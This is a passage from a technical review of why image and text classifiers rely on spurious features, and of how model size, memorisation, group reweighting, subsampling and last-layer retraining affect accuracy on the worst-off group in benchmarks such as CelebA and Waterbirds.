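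A small model has too few noise features to memorise the training examples. If it relies on the spurious feature, it gets the minority examples wrong, and reweighting makes those errors add more to the training loss. It therefore uses the core feature, even though it then makes more errors on the majority. This explains why the models that did best on the worst group in CelebA and Waterbirds were small ones trained with reweighting.

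### Counting the examples to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues simulated random-feature models trained with a reweighted loss on 2,700 majority-group examples and 300 minority-group examples. Each input had 100 core numbers with a noise variance of 100 and 100 spurious numbers with a noise variance of 1. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%.

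By a rough count, a model that relies on the spurious numbers has fewer examples to memorise. The average of the 100 core numbers equals the label plus noise with variance 1. A rule based on the sign of that average is wrong whenever the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens about 16% of the time, or for about 476 of the 3,000 examples. The average of the spurious numbers has a noise variance of only 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the attribute, and a rule based on it gets only the 300 minority examples wrong. If the groups were equal in size, the spurious rule would get 1,500 examples wrong, and the core rule would leave far fewer to memorise.

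The count is only an approximation, because the examples to be memorised need shifts of different sizes, and even correctly classified examples may need a small one. In the simplified linear model, the squared shifts add up to about 1,080 units for the best fit with the spurious feature alone and about 1,390 for the best fit with the core feature alone. The total is still lower for the spurious feature, but the difference is smaller than the count suggests. With balanced groups, the total for the spurious fit would be 3,000 units.

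A model can also combine the two features. The large models in the simulation must have used the core feature to some extent, because they misclassified only about 55% of new minority examples, and a model that used only the spurious feature would misclassify nearly all of them.

### When larger models help

Sagawa and colleagues then varied the simulated data, and in several cases the largest models did best. When they removed the link between the spurious numbers and the attribute, an overparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error. When they made the majority and minority groups equal in size, large models beat every small one. Raising the majority's share made both small and large models worse and increased the harm from size. Based on this analysis, they recommended discarding majority examples, and large models trained that way did well on the worst group.

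They also varied the noise in the spurious numbers while keeping the core numbers the same. Increasing model size harmed the worst group only when the spurious numbers were at least as informative as the core ones. Varying the noise hardly affected small models.

Comparing only the errors of the core and spurious rules gives the wrong turning point. When the two kinds of numbers are equally noisy, the spurious rule misclassifies about 681 training examples and the core rule misclassifies 476, so by this comparison large models should use the core feature. But a rule that adds the two averages together makes only about 362 mistakes, because combining them cancels some of the noise for the majority. On the minority, where the two averages point in opposite directions, the combined rule does no better than guessing. A spurious feature can therefore harm the minority even when it is no clearer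 than the core feature, as long as the two usually agree.

A strong L2 penalty, which stopped large models from fitting all the training data, improved their worst-group error under reweighting but worsened their average error. At the first penalty strength tested, a small model still did best on CelebA and in the simulation, while larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds. With a penalty 100 times as strong, larger models did better in the simulation as well. The stronger penalty was not tried on CelebA because of the computing cost. So the harm from size depends on letting the model fit all or nearly all of the training data.

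### The theorem

For the linear model, Sagawa and colleagues proved that large models fail on the worst group under the following conditions, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ are the numbers of majority and minority examples.

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Majority share at least $1-\frac{1}{2001}$ | at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example |
| $n_{\text{min}}\geq 100$ | at least 200,000 majority examples in total |
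| $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}\geq 1$ | the core feature alone is wrong at least 16% of the time |
| $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}\leq \frac{1}{16\ln(100\,n_{\text{maj}})}$ | the spurious feature is almost free of noise |
| $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}\leq \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}$ | memorising is not too cheap |

Under these conditions, there is some number $N_0$ such that any model with more than $N_0$ noise features has, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. With no noise features, the reweighted model has a worst-group error below 1/4. This part of the theorem assumes unlimited data, a majority share of exactly $1-\frac{1}{2001}$, a core noise variance of 1 and a spurious feature with no noise.

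To make the comparison of norms precise, the proof first constructs a classifier that ignores the core feature, gives the spurious feature a parameter of 1.3125 and memorises every minority example. The spurious feature is always within 0.2 of +1 or −1, so a majority example has a margin of at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05, above the required 1. A minority example's margin can start as low as −1.575, and memorisation adds 2.61, which lifts it above 1. The squared norm of this classifier is about $1.7+6.8\,n_{\text{min}}/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, so the minimum-norm classifier's squared norm can't be larger than that.

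That limits how much the minimum-norm classifier can memorise, so it can substantially shift its predictions on at most one in 200 majority examples. Without the spurious feature, noise in the core feature would force it to memorise a much larger share of them. It therefore has to use the spurious feature, which causes errors on the minority group.

The theorem's conditions are much more extreme than those in the datasets. In CelebA, blond men are about one in 117 training photographs, and in Waterbirds there are 19 majority examples for each minority one. The simulations show harm at 9 to 1, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for the harm but far from necessary. The theorem also compares only a model that has no noise features with one that has very many, and doesn't cover the cases in between. Its model grows by adding input dimensions, a weakness shared by the linear model that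 Maity and colleagues set aside but not by the random-feature simulations.

Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. In many image tasks, the core feature is perfectly reliable but harder to compute. For example, a careful observer can always tell a waterbird from a landbird. They left that case to future work.

### Later work on memorising

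*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies data in which the core feature determines the label exactly, so the best possible predictor on the training data does not need the shortcut. Models trained by gradient descent on the standard cross-entropy loss still rely on it, which the paper attributes to their tendency to maximise margins.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolate the effect of memorisation using a linear model. Its inputs contain a core feature, a spurious feature and noise specific to each example. The spurious feature has a larger scale, so the model learns it sooner, and in their illustration it agrees with the label in 90% of the training data. Without the noise, the model first fits the majority using the spurious feature, then has to use the core feature to reduce its loss on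 the minority, and ends up classifying new examples from both groups correctly. With the noise, the model can fit the minority by memorising those examples, and training then no longer pushes it towards the core feature.

They prove both outcomes in the limit of unlimited data and a vanishing L2 penalty. The proof requires the spurious feature to agree with the label in only 50.1% of the training data, compared with more than 99.9% in the 2020 theorem, but it requires the feature's scale to be large relative to the noise. So the mechanism can operate without a very small minority group, provided that the shortcut is quick enough to learn.

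Whether real networks do this is harder to establish. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet50 on Waterbirds, then set the few neurons (channels of a convolutional layer) with the largest gradients or parameters to zero. Removing up to three neurons changed training accuracy by at most 2.15 percentage points in the majority groups, but by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, so these neurons seemed to matter much more for the training images than for new ones. They found a similar pattern for the minority group in CelebA.

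This only weakly supports memorising. The largest change corresponds to 22 of the 184 training photographs of landbirds on water. The network was also far from fitting its training data, with a training accuracy of 47.8% on that group and 69.6% on waterbirds on land, whereas Sagawa and colleagues described networks that fitted every minority example. When a network gets half of a group wrong, many of that group's pictures may be close to the decision boundary, where small changes to the network can flip the answer. The stable test accuracy counts against this alternative explanation, but an experiment on a fully fitted network would be a better test.

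### Shortcuts without memorising

The argument above concerns the end of training, while recent theory concerns the beginning, when a network may learn a shortcut before it has memorised anything.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse a simplified description of very wide networks. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the data, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

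$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

On Waterbirds, where the majority groups make up 95% of the training data, the condition holds if the spurious feature is at least about 1.1 times as strong as the core one. With equal groups, the left side is zero, so the condition can never hold. When it does hold, there is a period early in training when the expected loss is below $\ln 2$, the loss from guessing, on every majority example and above it on every minority example. In a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds, the response to backgrounds alone settled much sooner than the response to birds alone.

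A shortcut can also slow learning of the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network whose inputs are $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (exclusive or, or XOR), a rule no linear classifier can learn. The third number is a spurious feature that usually equals the label. The network trains on fresh examples at each step, so it cannot benefit from memorising them.

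They prove that the network learns the spurious feature first, at an exponential rate. Once it classifies the majority confidently, those examples contribute little to further learning, and the XOR rule stays suppressed. If the minority's share shrinks faster than $1/\ln d$ as $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the minority, even after enough training to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

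With a larger minority, the outcome can be different. In their simulations with 100 input dimensions, some neurons eventually learned the XOR rule while others kept the spurious feature, and accuracy on the minority became high. For a simplified version with a single neuron, they derive the rate at which the core feature grows once the network has learned the shortcut, where $\lambda$ is the minority's share:

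$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.28 for a 5% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so the core feature takes about three times as long to catch up with the 1% minority. The shortcut fails only on the minority's examples, so having fewer of them weakens the training signal for learning anything else.

Training noise may also matter. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) treat training examples as players in a game, whose influence on the network rises or falls over time. They conclude that computing each update from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while small random batches favour core features. In experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding noise to the images increased it. Their theory assumes that separate parts of the network have already specialised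 in the shortcut and the core feature.

Li and colleagues' argument depends on randomness in the updates. The XOR result also uses random batches, so it seems to conflict with theirs, but its updates contained little randomness because the proof requires large batches and the simulations used 5,000 examples at a time.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study the effect of model size under ordinary training. They measure how strongly a model's output still follows the original label after they replace the core feature with an unrelated one, for example by pasting a truck over a boat on a blue background. In linear regression with more examples than input dimensions and no L2 penalty, this dependence is zero on average. Adding the penalty makes it positive by spreading the model's reliance across correlated features.

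They then prove that a random-feature model with far more features than examples behaves like linear regression with an L2 penalty, even when the developer applies none. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the network's non-linear function and the ratio of input dimensions to training examples. In one simulation with a common function, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 and the model clearly relied on the spurious feature. With an almost linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the model relied on that feature very little.

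In this theory, the hidden penalty stops changing once the model has enough features. A very large model can rely on the shortcut even though a plain linear model would not, but making it even larger doesn't change that reliance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest test error on data like the training data always produces some reliance on the spurious feature, because a blue background does help identify boats when most boats are photographed at sea. The penalty therefore can't be treated simply as a defect.

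## Why studies of model size disagree

Pham and colleagues found that larger models helped the worst group or left it unchanged, while Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models harmed it. Both used CelebA and Waterbirds, so the choice of datasets cannot explain the difference. The experiments differed in their training objective, their use of pretraining and how they increased model size. Whether developers balance the classes and whether the model fits all its training data may also matter.

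### The training objective

Sagawa and colleagues trained their CelebA networks in three ways, and the effect of size was different each time.

| Training | Worst-group test error on CelebA as the network grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | above 50% at every size |
| Group reweighting | rises from 25.6% to over 60% |
| Ordinary training after group subsampling | falls, to 15.1% for an overparameterised network |

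The type of network was the same throughout, but the subsampled networks made 500 passes over their much smaller dataset instead of 50.

So the harm from size is specific to group reweighting, where small networks have an advantage that larger ones lose. Pham and colleagues studied ordinary training, under which even small networks fail on blond men, so increasing size can do little further harm. They also repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds without reweighting. Worst-group error fell as the number of features grew, then stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 features.

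The 2020 paper reports the harm under group reweighting, and its CelebA networks were ResNet10s. LaBonte and colleagues instead describe its experiments as using ResNet18s of increasing width trained without class balancing, which wrongly implies that two studies of ordinary training contradict each other.

### What a larger model adds

A larger pretrained network has probably learned more useful features from ImageNet than a smaller one. In the Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, every model used the output of the same ResNet18, and the larger models only had more random combinations of that output. These gave the classifier more ways to fit individual photographs but no new information about birds. This would explain why replacing the whole network helped on Waterbirds and adding random features did not.

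Pretraining alone doesn't determine whether larger models help or harm the worst group, though. Those Waterbirds models used pretrained features, and larger ones still did worse on the worst group under reweighting. The CelebA ResNet10s, for which the 2020 paper describes no pretraining, improved as they got larger once the groups were equal in size.

### Finetuning with balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2024. They finetuned pretrained models (continued training them on the new task) with and without class balancing. The image models were ConvNeXt-V2, a newer relative of ResNet, in six sizes from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters. The language models were BERTs in five sizes from 4.4 to 109 million. (The paper's text gives the overall range as 3.4 to 101 million, which doesn't match its list of models.) They used the same settings for every size, ran each experiment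 three times and did not stop training early. On CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

With suitable class balancing, worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among models that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, it stayed flat or fell as models grew, with the worst declines on CivilComments.

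The best method depended on the dataset. On CelebA, discarding non-blond photographs until the classes were equal in size worked best. On Waterbirds, discarding photographs of landbirds lowered worst-group accuracy, because it also cut the number showing landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

The CelebA result fits the earlier explanation based on memorisation. Class subsampling discards only non-blond photographs, so the share of men who are blond rises from 2% to about 11%. A male face becomes a less reliable sign of non-blond hair, and a network that relies on it must memorise a larger share of the men as exceptions. Class balancing can therefore weaken a spurious feature even without gender labels.

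The 40-point figure needs more caution. It appears to come from MultiNLI, which no BERT model fitted completely. MultiNLI's labels are already balanced, so there is no unbalanced version to compare it with, and the gain is not evidence that balancing matters. The smallest BERT may also be bad at comparing sentences in general, in which case part of the gain comes from a larger model being better at the task, whether or not the sentences contain negation words.

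LaBonte and colleagues also reran the 2021 comparison of pretrained ResNets, using their own training settings. On Waterbirds, class balancing made the improvement with size much stronger, whether they finetuned the whole network or trained only its last layer. On CelebA, class balancing greatly raised worst-group accuracy, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones, as in 2021. ConvNeXt-V2 did improve with size on CelebA, as did the Swin Transformer, another type of image network. LaBonte and colleagues don't explain why ResNets and ConvNeXt-V2 differ.

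### Zero training error

In the 2020 experiments, the harm grew as worst-group training error fell to zero, and a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit reduced it. The later experiments suggest that large models can be safe even when they fit all their data. With suitable class balancing, ConvNeXt-V2 models kept improving on the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA well past the interpolation threshold.

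CivilComments is the exception. Its worst-group accuracy fell slightly once the models were large enough to fit every comment, and LaBonte and colleagues leave the reason open. They point to the 2020 linear model, in which large models do harm only when the spurious feature is clear enough relative to the core feature, and suggest that Waterbirds and CelebA may not meet that condition.

That could be right, since a word such as "Muslim" is easy to detect and toxicity often isn't. The other quantity in the linear model, the majority's share, would lead us to expect the opposite result, with CivilComments as the safer dataset. The background matches the bird in 95% of Waterbirds training photographs, whereas only 62% of CivilComments examples are either toxic comments that name an identity or harmless ones that don't. Disagreement over what counts as toxic could also play a part, because a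 model that fits every label must fit the doubtful ones too, but the experiments don't test this.

### Which error a study reports

Average accuracy can rise with model size while worst-group accuracy falls, as happened in 2020 experiments that used reweighting. LaBonte and colleagues also report that average accuracy rose with size whether or not they balanced the classes, but their plots of this show accuracy on the training data.

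How closely model size tracks accuracy also depends on which group is measured. Sarridis and colleagues broke down their results on UrbanCars by whether the background and the added object matched the type of car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 where both matched and 0.16 where both conflicted. The amount of pretraining data, by contrast, correlated with accuracy in all the subgroups. They conclude that larger models get better at using context, which helps when the context is a good guide but is unreliable otherwise.

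Most published comparisons of models report averages, which may help explain why so many people expect larger models to help every group. That doesn't explain why the 2020 and 2021 studies disagree, since both reported worst-group error, averaged over the last ten passes of training.

### Missing features or badly weighted ones

A large model that fails on blond men might never have learned to recognise blond hair on a man, or it might have learned the right features but given them too little weight. The second problem is much easier to fix.

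In most image networks, all the layers except the last turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer is a linear classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the features contain the information needed, a developer can keep them and replace only the last layer.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, located the problem in the last layer. They trained networks in the ordinary way and found that the groups formed fairly distinct clusters in the features, so the network had information that its predictions were not using well. They then tried two corrections that leave the features alone:

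1. Retrain only the last layer, for example on data with examples of the larger groups discarded.
2. Keep the last layer but give each value of the attribute its own decision threshold. The ordinary rule might call a person blond when the score is above zero. The corrected rule uses one cut-off for men and another for women, chosen on held-out data.

Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training itself. After Menon and colleagues applied a correction, increasing model size could reduce both worst-group and average error. A practical drawback of the threshold method is that the developer must know the attribute of every new case, whereas retraining needs attributes only for the examples used to retrain.

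Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested more directly whether networks learn core features. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the photographs. They tested each network on new photographs and on photographs with the background replaced by plain grey.

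| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal photographs | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained without any photographs of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It misclassified most photographs in its worst group, but with the background removed it recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

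Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This helps explain why separate thresholds can work. If a water background raises scores by a similar amount for every bird, a higher threshold for pictures with water offsets the increase.

ImageNet contains many birds, so the network in the Waterbirds test may have already learned bird features during pretraining. To address this, a further experiment used a small ResNet20 trained from scratch on artificial pictures made of two halves. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature. The bottom half was the core feature and showed one of two harder digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version.

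When the spurious top half of the picture always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of picture. A new linear classifier, fitted to the same network's features using group-balanced data, recovered the core feature well for digits and clothes but not for cars and trucks. When the match was 99% or 95%, the new classifier recovered the core feature in all three cases, nearly as well as a network trained without the spurious half. A network can therefore fail to learn a core feature, but in these tests it did so only when the spurious feature matched the label perfectly and the core feature was much harder to learn than the spurious one.

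### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this into a method called deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the ordinary way, discarded the last layer and fitted a new one on a small group-balanced set of held-out examples. They fitted ten such layers on different random balanced sets and averaged them. For CelebA, each set contains at most 728 photographs, because the validation data include only 182 blond men.

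| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The CivilComments figures use the version that records the eight identities separately. On all four datasets, the worst group gained far more than the average lost. The results are close to those of group DRO, although the method uses group labels only for held-out examples.

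A ResNet50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, many more than the number of photographs in a balanced CelebA set. The new layer can therefore easily fit every example, and Stromberg and colleagues point out that weighting the loss is then ineffective. Discarding examples avoids that problem. Kirichenko and colleagues also added a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

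They found that held-out examples worked significantly better than training examples, which Menon and colleagues had reused. A likely reason is that a network that already fits its training examples, including the ones it memorised, has features that make those examples look easy, so a new last layer has few errors to learn from.

None of this work varied model size directly. The link to size comes from the corrected models of 2021 and from the ResNets in which LaBonte and colleagues trained only the last layer. On Waterbirds, larger ResNets did better even though their features were frozen, as long as the classes were balanced. This suggests that the larger pretrained networks had better features and that balancing let the classifier use them. The harm that Sagawa's group found on Waterbirds also arose entirely in the classifier, since the underlying ResNet18 never changed.

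### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Last-layer retraining had also seemed to help when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data, which was puzzling. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the training features of each class collapse towards a single point dominated by the majority, while held-out features do not. Their experiments didn't support this, since the collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

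They found a simpler explanation in the group balance of the held-out set. Retraining did no better than ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of networks trained in the ordinary way on the same amount of data with the same group balance.

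Replacing the last layer does not help by itself, because a new layer fitted to unbalanced data acquires the same bias. But the experiments support the claim that the features are good enough. Hill and colleagues report that retraining the last layer could match the worst-group accuracy of a network trained with the best class-balancing method, even when the original network had been trained with a worse method.

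*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives further evidence that the weights are at fault. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen features, and it tends to rely on the simplest ones. Whitening reduces this tendency by transforming the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. It appeared to improve robustness on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI without changing the network. It can't be relied on in every case, because the simple features may not be the spurious ones.

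Other results show the limits of retraining only the last layer. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) examines pictures that combine a handwritten digit, the spurious feature, with an object from CIFAR-10. The network's earlier layers responded to the digit and the object in different parts of the picture. Many image networks then average each feature over the whole picture, which mixes the two responses. A new last layer receives only this mixture and can't fully separate it. On a measure of how much predictions depended on the object, ordinary training scored 69.9% and last-layer retraining scored 81.6%.

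*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reached a similar conclusion using medical data. Retraining the last layer could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. A model can therefore have good worst-group accuracy on a benchmark and still partly rely on these correlations.

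### The direction of the effect by setting

The table covers the effect of larger models on the worst or minority group. "Flat" means no clear change with size.

| Setting | Source | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from scratch | Pham and colleagues | flat |
| Ordinary training, pretrained | Pham and colleagues | helps on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |
| Ordinary training, random-feature theory | Maity and colleagues | helps or does no harm in regression |
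| Group reweighting, zero training error | Sagawa and colleagues | harms |
| Group reweighting, strong L2 penalty | Sagawa and colleagues | seems to help on Waterbirds, still harms on CelebA |
| Group subsampling | Sagawa and colleagues | helps |
| Finetuning with no class balancing or an unsuitable method | LaBonte and colleagues | flat or harms |
| Finetuning with suitable class balancing, ConvNeXt-V2 | LaBonte and colleagues | helps on Waterbirds and CelebA |
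| Finetuning with suitable class balancing, ResNet | LaBonte and colleagues | helps on Waterbirds, flat on CelebA |
| Finetuned BERT on CivilComments, past the threshold | LaBonte and colleagues | harms slightly |
| Finetuned BERT on MultiNLI, never reaching the threshold | LaBonte and colleagues | helps greatly |
| Ordinary training, then a corrected last layer or threshold | Menon and colleagues | can help |
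| Image-text models without further training, matched pairs | Sarridis and colleagues | no consistent gain |

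## The case that balancing the data is enough

In the 2020 experiments, larger models did better on the worst group once the groups were equal in size, which suggests that the balance between groups matters more than model size. Balancing doesn't require new data, because examples can be dropped from the larger groups. After this subsampling, ordinary training often does about as well on the worst group as methods designed to improve worst-group performance.

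### Training on 3.4% of CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling outperformed reweighting in overparameterised models, even though it kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training photographs and less than 5% of those in Waterbirds. Earlier research on imbalanced data had concluded that reweighting usually does at least as well as subsampling, which seems natural because reweighting balances the groups without discarding any data.

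| Training on CelebA | Photographs used | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, ordinary training | 162,770 | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Smallest network, group reweighting | 162,770 | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, group subsampling | 5,548 | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The subsampled network beat the best reweighted one by more than ten percentage points on the worst group and matched it on average. It misclassified about 1,300 more of the 19,962 test photographs than a network trained the ordinary way. But it misclassified at most 27 of the 180 blond men, while ordinary training misclassified more than 90. Which network is better depends on what it will be used for.

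With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and simulated data, as the memorisation account predicts. Sagawa and colleagues saw a tension in these results, because larger models and more data both reduce average error, but a low worst-group error seemed to require either a smaller model or less data.

### Seven methods on four datasets

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether balancing the data could compete with more elaborate methods. They trained ResNet50 on the two image datasets and BERT on the two text datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the L2 penalty, and ran each combination five times.

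Just Train Twice, one of the two elaborate methods, needs no group labels in training. It trains a network briefly, then trains another on data in which the examples the first one got wrong are repeated many times. The other method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the worst group's loss, $\max_g L_g(f)$. In practice, it keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of the groups with the highest loss during training. Balancing instead gives every group the same influence throughout training.

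Group DRO also has to stop short of fitting the training data perfectly. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues found that with default settings its accuracy on CelebA's worst group was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss left in any group, so there is little for the method to reduce. With early stopping, accuracy on the worst group was 88.3%.

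The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Idrissi and colleagues found.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class subsampling | no | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
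| Class oversampling | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group oversampling | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2%, while group oversampling and group DRO both average 81.3%. There was no statistically significant difference on those three among the methods that use group labels. Group subsampling was also much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass over the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

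Balancing added less to well-tuned ordinary training than one might expect from the 2020 results. Group subsampling added 10.5 percentage points on CivilComments, 5.9 on CelebA, 3.6 on Waterbirds and 1.3 on MultiNLI. Class subsampling did worse than ordinary training on every dataset except CelebA, where the two tied. Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling and suggest that it can discard most of an already tiny group.

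### Why a larger class moves the boundary

Learning theory usually gives no reason to throw data away. Standard guarantees limit the error of the worst classifier that fits all the training examples, and removing examples only lets more classifiers fit, which weakens the guarantee. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) instead studies the maximum-margin classifier, which training tends towards when a linear model can separate the classes.

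With a single feature, this classifier is a threshold midway between the two classes' nearest examples, and no other examples affect it. A larger class is more likely to include an example far out towards the smaller class, which pushes the threshold in that direction.

Suppose the feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The large class has 10,000 examples centred on −4, and the small class has 100 examples centred on +4. The two classes have equal error rates if the threshold is at 0.

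1. One normal draw in 10,000 lies more than 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest example of the large class is typically at about −4 + 3.72 = −0.28.
2. One draw in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest example of the small class is typically at about 4 − 2.33 = 1.67.
3. The threshold is halfway between them, at about 0.70.

In general, the threshold shifts by $\frac{1}{2}(U(p)-U(m))$, where $p$ and $m$ are the sizes of the two classes and $U(t)$ is the value that one draw in $t$ exceeds. The effect on new cases is large, because the threshold is now 3.3 standard deviations from the small class's centre instead of 4.

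| Training examples, large and small class | Typical threshold | Error, small class | Error, large class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0 | 0.0032% | 0.0032% |
| 10,000 and 100 | 0.70 | 0.048% | 0.00013% |

Keeping the 9,900 examples instead of discarding them raises the small class's error about fifteenfold. But if new cases arrive in the same proportions as the full training data, it also cuts the average error to about a fifth, because nearly all of those cases belong to the large class. Discarding the examples therefore helps the small class but raises the average error, as it did on CelebA.

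Subsampling removes the systematic shift but not the noise from having only 100 examples of each class. The extremes of such small samples vary, so the fitted threshold typically lands about 0.3 standard deviations to one side of the midpoint, which roughly triples the error of the class on that side.

The argument depends on how the data are distributed. If each class is spread uniformly over an interval of width 1, no example can lie beyond the end of the interval, and the most extreme of 100 examples is within about 0.01 of it. Increasing one class to 10,000 examples then moves the threshold by only about 0.005. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, for data like this, training on the full dataset has a fixed chance of doing at least as well as subsampling, however large the dataset, so subsampling can't be reliably better.

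When the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts because the majority groups' extreme examples determine its direction. The classifier then uses the spurious feature as if the minority groups were absent. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove this when the majority's extremes reach beyond the minority's by more than twice the distance that the spurious feature shifts a group from the centre. This condition is demanding. In their example with normally distributed data, 10,000 examples in each majority group and 100 in each minority group would meet it only if the spurious feature had at most about 12% of the core feature's weight. The theorem therefore covers mild reliance on a shortcut, but doesn't explain networks that get most of a minority group wrong.

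Chaudhuri and colleagues also checked whether the theory is relevant to real networks. Fitting the last layer of a ResNet50 to group-subsampled data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were almost the same when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to four combinations that held about 99% of the variation, which is closer to the low-dimensional setting of the theory. Within each group, these combined features had long tails and did not look uniform. They conclude only that tails might contribute to the success of subsampling.

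Later experiments support that caution. Hill and colleagues retrained last layers for ten times the usual number of steps and found that they had still not reached the maximum-margin classifier that the theory describes, so last layers in practice stop well short of it. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The practical advice still holds, since worst-group accuracy in the same experiments mostly followed the group balance of the retraining data, but the tails of the distribution may not be the main reason that balancing helps.

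### When more majority data cannot help

A different argument applies to every learning algorithm, linear or not. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, asked how well the best possible algorithm can do on the hardest problem it might face. (Undersampling is another name for subsampling.) They measured excess risk, the error above that of the best possible classifier, on test data with equal numbers from each class. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which

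$$\text{excess risk}\ \geq\ \frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of training examples in the smaller class. The number in the larger class does not appear, so adding more of those examples can't remove this error.

Suppose a developer has unlimited data on one class and 100 examples of the other. The right answer for a new case depends on which class is more common among cases like it. The developer knows exactly how common such cases are in the large class, but can only estimate roughly how common they are in the small one.

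The theorem holds under three conditions:

- The input is a single number between 0 and 1. Chatterji and colleagues expect the result to extend to more dimensions.
- The density of each class changes gradually, so that its values at two points differ by no more than the distance between the points.
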